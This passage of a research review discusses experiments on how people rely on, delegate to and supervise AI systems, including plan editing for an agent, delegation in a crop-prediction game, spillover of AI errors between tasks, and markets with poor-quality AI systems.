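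He and colleagues write in their abstract that chat gave people a better understanding of the AI and more trust in it than the dashboard did, but they report no significant difference on either measure in their results section. The experiment is better evidence about the effects of having explanations than about whether chat is better than a dashboard.

The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. A fluent answer could easily create this illusion, but the researchers inferred it from people's behaviour and ratings and didn't measure it directly. In the thesis, He suggests that analogies may create the same illusion and so cause over-reliance. The skin-lesion results don't support this, because people who saw analogies kept their right answers slightly more often than people who saw only the AI's verdict.

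### Working through the AI's steps

People might judge an answer better if they did some of the reasoning before seeing it. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, tested this with 233 people, who checked ten factual claims against extracts from Wikipedia. The AI divided each claim into three parts. For a claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services, people had to check whether the agreement was a treaty, whether it was meant to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and whether every member of the World Trade Organization had joined it.

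Some participants judged each claim as a whole. Others judged its three parts first, then saw the AI's answers beside their own. Working through the parts helped when the AI's final advice was wrong, but it didn't improve accuracy or appropriate reliance overall. It also made people rely on the AI less, and since the AI was right on seven claims out of ten, this would have led them to reject some good advice too.

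Another group had to rate how useful each document was, which the researchers hoped would make them read more carefully. This group did worse, which He and colleagues attribute to the extra mental effort.

People who judged the parts more accurately also relied on the AI more appropriately. The researchers take this as a sign that the method works if people pay enough attention to the steps. But someone who is good at checking facts would probably do well on both measures anyway.

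### Editing and approving an agent's plan

Checking the steps matters more when an AI can act on them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examines how people supervise an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks using tools such as banking or booking software. The agent used GPT-3.5 and worked in a simulation, with no real money. It wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into a single action. The 248 participants supervised it on six everyday tasks.

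In one task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan has one main step for logging in to the account and another for making both transactions. Each step can produce only one action, so although the plan looks sensible, the agent logs in, buys the euros and never sells the dollars. Participants who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the second step in two. They could also add, delete or reword steps.

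Participants who supervised the execution saw each action before it happened, such as a currency purchase with the account and amount filled in. They could approve it, give feedback so that the agent tried again, or choose another action and enter the details themselves. However, they could not go back and add a step missing from the plan. The researchers compared people who had both kinds of control with people who had one or neither.

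| Tasks completed correctly | No control | Approve actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book television repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

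Neither kind of control made a significant difference on average. Editing made the currency exchange possible, but nearly nine in ten people who could edit the plan still failed to complete both transactions. In the alarm task, the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 on weekday mornings, except on Thursday, when it should ring at eight in the evening. The agent had planned this correctly, and letting people edit the plan significantly reduced success. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and on average they made all three of the originally perfect plans worse.

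Approving the agent's actions helped people most with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who saw this choice before it took effect could correct it, though more than three-quarters of them still ended up with the wrong result.

The researchers also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome, and counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups scored about 50%. The agent had written three perfect plans and three flawed ones, so anyone who trusted all six would also score 50%. Among people who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

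This measure is somewhat harsh. The credit-card plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number, so the researchers counted trust in it as misplaced. But the agent completed the task 78% of the time without human help, and people who expected it to succeed were usually right. The researchers measured trust in the outcome separately and found it was calibrated about 65% of the time. Control over the actions did not improve this calibration, but it made the work more demanding and left people less confident.

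Gadiraju and his colleagues suggest that neat organisation leads people to trust plans even when the plans are wrong. But the currency task was an odd test of this, because its plan was wrong only under a rule allowing one action per step. People had learned the rule in a tutorial, and those who forgot it had no reason to object to the plan.

The success rates are also out of date. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than the models behind agents in 2026, and even with a perfect plan the agent failed about a third of the time. A better agent would make fewer mistakes for people to fix, so if people kept editing plans as freely, they would be more likely to make a good plan worse.

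Hiding the steps also causes problems. A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people guided a coding agent but saw only its programs' output. The agent never fully completed a task, because people could not trace the faults they saw to their causes in the code.

### When explanations have helped

Some other researchers have had better results. In a study that He and colleagues cite, Dylan Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel, a chat system for questioning a prediction model. Most participants preferred it to the alternative, and it improved their performance. Xinru Wang and Ming Yin reported in 2021 that explanations can reduce under-reliance, and Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that they can reduce over-reliance. But He and colleagues note that such benefits vary widely between settings. In fact-checking, for example,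 Chenglei Si and colleagues found that a language model's convincing explanations led people to over-rely on it when it was wrong.

Telling people about an AI's weaknesses may be more useful than explaining its answers. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin found in 2022 that a tutorial on a system's limitations reduced over-reliance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK rated an AI's predictions about skin lesions. Some first saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction. Of the five introductions tested, only this one reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance. But the particular cases people saw had a much larger effect, and the study measured trust, not whether people followed the AI's advice.

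In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed the AI's explanations according to how much the user trusted it. They tested lay people on science questions and doctors on diagnoses. After each of 30 questions, participants learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI. The AI gave reasons for its next recommendation when trust was low, and reasons the recommendation might be wrong when trust was high.

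Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when they trusted it less. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. Adapting the explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses also reduced over-reliance, but not under-reliance.

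These gains are larger than any in the Delft experiments, though each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people. The method doesn't require knowing which recommendations are wrong. It pushes people towards the AI when they trust it too little and away from it when they trust it too much, whereas the explanations in the loan experiment pushed everyone towards it. An assistant would still need a measure of its user's trust at each moment. Srinivasan and Thomason could not predict this accurately from people's behaviour, so they had to keep asking people how much they trusted the AI.

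## How do the task, earlier AI errors and money change people's use of AI?

Whether people use an AI depends partly on how it presents its advice, but they may also turn to it more when a task is hard or avoid it because it failed at something else. Gadiraju has studied these influences with Salimzadeh and with Alexander Erlei of the University of Göttingen. In most of the experiments with Erlei, people can delegate, which means handing a decision to the AI before seeing its answer. RAIR and RSR don't apply to delegation, so the researchers count how often people delegate and compare the AI's accuracy with that of the participants.

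### Harder tasks and uncertain outcomes

Salimzadeh distinguishes diagnostic tasks, such as deciding whether a mole is malignant, from prognostic ones, such as predicting whether the patient will be well in five years. The answer to a diagnostic question already exists, whereas even the best possible adviser will sometimes get a prognosis wrong through bad luck. One wrong prognosis is therefore weaker evidence against an AI than one wrong diagnosis.

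Salimzadeh compared the complexity of the tasks used in earlier research, then studied uncertainty with trip-planning tasks. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) cites both projects as evidence that people misjudge their own performance on complex or uncertain tasks, and so delegate badly. In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju studied the question with people who decide together with a peer.

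Erlei and his colleagues' own experiment gives an idea of how much difficulty matters. Their 611 participants played a farmer who must predict how much water two fictional crops need, in thousands of gallons, from the hours of sunshine, the temperature and the wind speed. The researchers calculated the true need as follows, adding a random error each time:

- Easy crop = 40 + 0.1 × sunshine + 0.9 × wind
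- Hard crop = 40 + 0.15 × sunshine + 0.55 × temperature − 0.3 × wind

With ten hours of sunshine, 70°F and a wind of 20 km/h, the easy crop needs 59 and the hard crop 74. Participants never saw the formulas, but for the easy crop the researchers told them to ignore temperature and concentrate on wind, which is enough to get close. They got no hint for the hard crop.

Participants studied 20 past rounds, including the AI's predictions and errors for each crop, and then practised for ten rounds with feedback. In the ten rounds that counted, they entered a prediction for each of the two crops and chose whether to submit it or the AI's. They could not see the AI's prediction and got no more feedback. Each submitted prediction earned 35 coins minus one for every unit it was off, and 14 coins were worth £1.

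When the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops, people delegated the hard crop in 71% to 78% of rounds but the easy crop in only 46% to 52%. They were right that the AI had a bigger advantage on the hard crop, where their own predictions were off by 12 to 14 units on average, compared with 8 to 9 on the easy one. But the AI was off by only about 2.5 units on either crop, and at least 95% of participants did worse than it even on the easy one. A simple rule of thumb gave people enough confidence to predict for themselves, though nearly everyone would have earned more by delegating both crops.

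The kind of randomness made less difference. Half the participants saw a small random error in almost every round, while the other half saw none in 80% of rounds and sometimes a very large one in the rest. The second group delegated the hard crop somewhat less (71% against 78%), though the gap was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for attitudes to risk and skill with numbers. This group was also more confident in its own predictions for the hard crop, even though those predictions were worse. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the many error-free rounds made people feel they had found a rule. The first group may have been more aware of how little they knew because they saw random error in almost every round.

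### When errors on one task affect another

The experiment mainly tested choice independence, the principle that people's use of an AI on one task should not depend on how it performs on an unrelated task. The principle comes from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under uncertainty. Someone who prefers gamble X to gamble Y should still prefer X after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble, Z. Erlei and colleagues apply this idea to people's choice between their own forecast and an AI's.

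The study compared three versions of the AI. One made the best possible predictions for both crops, one was flawed only on the hard crop, and one was flawed only on the easy crop. Each flaw was large enough that about three-quarters of participants could beat the AI on the affected crop.

When the random errors were small and frequent, two groups of people decided whether to delegate the easy crop to an AI. Both had seen the AI miss by about 2.5 units on that crop. One group had also seen it do equally well on the hard crop, while the other had seen it miss the hard crop by an extra 30 units half the time. The first group delegated the easy crop 46% of the time and the second only 35%, although nothing about the easy crop differed between them. Keeping their own prediction cost the average participant in the second group about six coins, or 41p, if that prediction was drawn for payment.

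The table shows how often people delegated a crop on which the AI's predictions were as good as possible.

| Crop delegated | AI's record on the other crop | Small, frequent random errors | Large, rare random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Good | 46% | 52% |
| Easy | Flawed | 35% | 41% |
| Hard | Good | 78% | 71% |
| Hard | Flawed | 73% | 82% |

For the easy crop, the AI's failure elsewhere lowered delegation by 11 percentage points under both kinds of randomness. The evidence is firmer for small, frequent errors, because under the other kind the drop, from 52% to 41%, was not statistically significant in the researchers' simplest regression.

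When random errors were large and rare, people delegated the hard crop to the AI more often if it was bad at the easy crop, which Erlei and colleagues had not expected. People trusted this AI less in general but had more confidence in its predictions for the hard crop. Perhaps its steady mistakes on the easy crop made its many perfect predictions on the hard crop stand out. When random errors were small and frequent, there was no significant change.

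The two settings differed in both the random errors and the flawed AI's mistakes, so either could explain the reversal. In one setting, the random errors were small and frequent, and the flawed AI made big mistakes in half the rounds. In the other, the random errors were large and rare, and the flawed AI made moderate mistakes in every round.

People responded sensibly to the AI's flaws on the crop they were deciding about, at least when they had a rule to go by. On the easy crop, participants who could beat the flawed AI delegated 10% to 20% of the time, while those who couldn't beat it delegated 55% of the time. On the hard crop, even people who did worse than the flawed AI reduced their delegation to about 55%, although they would still have gained by delegating.

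### When is it reasonable to generalise?

Erlei and colleagues state that a spillover from one task to another is irrational only if the AI's performance on the first is uninformative about the second. When a system is unfamiliar, its performance on one task often is informative about another. Suppose a user thinks a new assistant is equally likely to be good or poor, where a good one is right 90% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, on any task. The user expects 70% accuracy. If the assistant then gets its first two answers wrong, the chance that it is good falls to about 4%, and the user should expect only about 52% accuracy on the next task.

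Direct experience should override this. If the assistant then gets 27 of 30 answers right on the second task, it is almost certainly a good one by the same calculation, and the two early mistakes no longer matter.

The farmers were closer to that later position. They had seen 30 rounds of the AI's results on each crop and a graph of its errors, so they had little need to guess about one crop from the other. The behaviour of those who faced large, rare random errors is especially hard to defend, because they delegated less even though the AI's failures on the hard crop did not significantly affect their estimates of its accuracy on the easy one.

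A cautious person might argue that a system with a serious fault in one place could develop a second one, and participants got no feedback in the paid rounds that would have revealed it. The two tasks were also very similar. Erlei and colleagues accept that some people may have formed a single impression of how well the AI predicts irrigation, and that the spillover might be weaker between less similar systems, such as a weather app and a self-driving car.

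### Writing in two languages

In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) looked for the same spillover in a more ordinary setting. They asked 32 people in writing-related jobs, all fluent in English and Spanish, to write one advertisement in each language for the World Wildlife Fund. Half began in English and half in Spanish. The writers could ask an AI assistant to draft text, continue a sentence or rework a passage, for instance by adding statistics. The assistant used a small version of Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024. This version did better in English than in Spanish on tests of following instructions and of persuasive language.

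Writers who began in English used the drafting tool 28 times for their English advertisement. Those who had worked in Spanish first used it 10 times for theirs, and their text resembled the AI's suggestions less. Writers used the tool more for the Spanish advertisement if they had worked in English first. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carried their experience in one language over to the other.

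The group that began in English used the tool more in both languages than the group that began in Spanish. A simpler explanation than spillover is that one group happened to include a few enthusiasts, who could produce the whole pattern with only 16 writers in each group. The Spanish result isn't a second confirmation of spillover, because it compares the same two groups. If there was a real spillover, it was easier to justify than in the crop experiment, because writers who began in Spanish had tried the assistant in English only during a tutorial, while the farmers had seen 30 rounds of results for each crop.

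Using the AI less did not noticeably make the advertisements less persuasive. In a second experiment, 720 people living in the United States each read an advertisement and divided £1.50 between themselves and the WWF. They gave 72p on average, and donations did not differ significantly by which group of writers had produced the text or whether AI had written all of it. The advertisements had very little effect on readers, so this was a poor test of whether using the AI less makes writing less persuasive.

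Readers could not tell whether an AI had helped write an advertisement. About 57% thought an AI had written it when none had been involved, compared with 54% when one had. But readers who suspected an AI were more likely to donate nothing. Spanish-speaking women accounted for nearly all of this difference. Those who thought an AI had written the advertisement gave 73p on average, compared with 94p among those who thought a person had. The researchers did not control what readers believed, so the suspicion may not have caused the smaller donations. Readers who found an advertisement unconvincing may have both given less and guessed that an AI wrote it.

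### Carrying expectations between tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked how people's expectations of one AI assistant change as they move between unrelated tasks. The 240 participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. They made ten decisions in each task, and the order of the tasks was random. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to the assistant, which the researchers had scripted to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the trips and 90% of the picture questions. After every decision, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

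Those estimates carried over to the next task. If a person's final estimate on one task was ten points higher, their first estimate on the next was about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues compare this with a rational user who starts afresh each time, but that standard seems too strict. Participants knew they were dealing with the same assistant and had not yet seen it attempt the new task, so it was reasonable to rely partly on their earlier estimates. Doing so misled them here because they would not have expected an assistant to be excellent with pictures and dreadful at grammar.

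Slow learning is a more serious problem because it prolongs the effect of a wrong first guess. The researchers compared each change in a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy with the change required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The required change depends on how firmly the person held the earlier belief. For example, if someone estimates the AI's accuracy at 50%, as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, one correct answer should raise the estimate to about 55%. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as the rule required.

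The researchers measured conviction by asking people in advance how a right or wrong answer would change their minds. Many replies made no sense, and the strictest analysis included fewer than half of the 7,200 decisions. Errors in the remaining replies would make people look slower to learn than they were, so "half as far" is a rough estimate.

The experiment also offers evidence on whether people misuse AI because they misjudge themselves or the system. The researchers measured self-confidence directly, whereas the experiment on the Dunning-Kruger effect had calculated it from people's scores. When they analyzed self-confidence and estimates of the AI's accuracy together, a ten-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy was associated with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and ten points more self-confidence with about 14% lower odds.

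### Choosing between good and bad systems

In these experiments people could use or ignore a single AI, but buyers in a real market choose among many and often can't tell which are good. Economists call this a market for lemons ("lemon" is slang for a bad used car). In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues simulated such a market with 330 participants, who made 30 decisions about skin lesions, loans and hotel reviews. For each decision, they could choose for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and they earned 10p if the answer was correct. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%.

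Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. In practice, a system might get a high accuracy label because it did well on a benchmark, then fail on new cases.

Even an imperfect label can change whether people should delegate to an AI system. If six of the ten systems are lemons, a system picked at random is right 45% of the time, compared with the 55% the researchers expected from people working alone. The label identifies four of the six lemons. A random pick from the remaining systems is right 65% of the time, so delegating becomes the better choice. If nine of the ten are lemons, a random pick is right only 34% of the time even with the label, so people should still decide for themselves.

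Without labels, participants delegated too little when lemons were scarce and too much when they were common, and they learned slowly from feedback. Labels did not change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. This improvement was enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it shrank when lemons dominated the market.

Erlei and colleagues also gave 30 people full information in a market where only one system in ten was good. The participants nearly always avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than if they had always used it. Lack of information can't explain this. The researchers mention risk aversion as a possible reason, but relying on oneself was riskier for almost everyone. Some participants may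 have overrated their own skill, and others may have wanted to make the decisions themselves.

The lemons were unusually bad, since a coin toss would be right 50% of the time on these yes-or-no questions. Real products that are only slightly worse than their rivals would harm users less but be harder to detect from experience.

### Bargaining with an AI

Erlei, Gadiraju and others have also studied how people bargain with an AI. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the split, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, since even £1 out of £10 is better than nothing. In practice, people often reject offers they consider unfair, even though they lose money by doing so.

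Their 2022 paper on the game, *For What It's Worth*, reports that people acted against their own financial interest to avoid bargaining with an AI. For example, a responder who expected £4 from an AI and £3 from a person would give up £1 to avoid the AI. Biswas and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that people generally prefer human counterparts in negotiations. They also cite an earlier ultimatum study by the group among those in which people behaved more selfishly when dealing with machines.

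Bargaining differs from taking advice because it has no right answer. In an advice experiment, a person who rejects a correct recommendation has made a mistake, and researchers look for a cause such as overconfidence or distrust. A responder who gives up £1 to deal with a human may not be mistaken, since they may think a person deserves the money more or dislike having a machine decide what they get. Better information about the AI would not necessarily change their choice, and it isn't clear that it should.

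The same preference could lead people to turn down good advice, and measures based on right and wrong answers would record this as under-reliance. The preference probably varies from place to place. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) cites research showing that people's cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries, but the crop and writing experiments recruited participants from Britain and the United States or from a narrow group of bilingual professionals.
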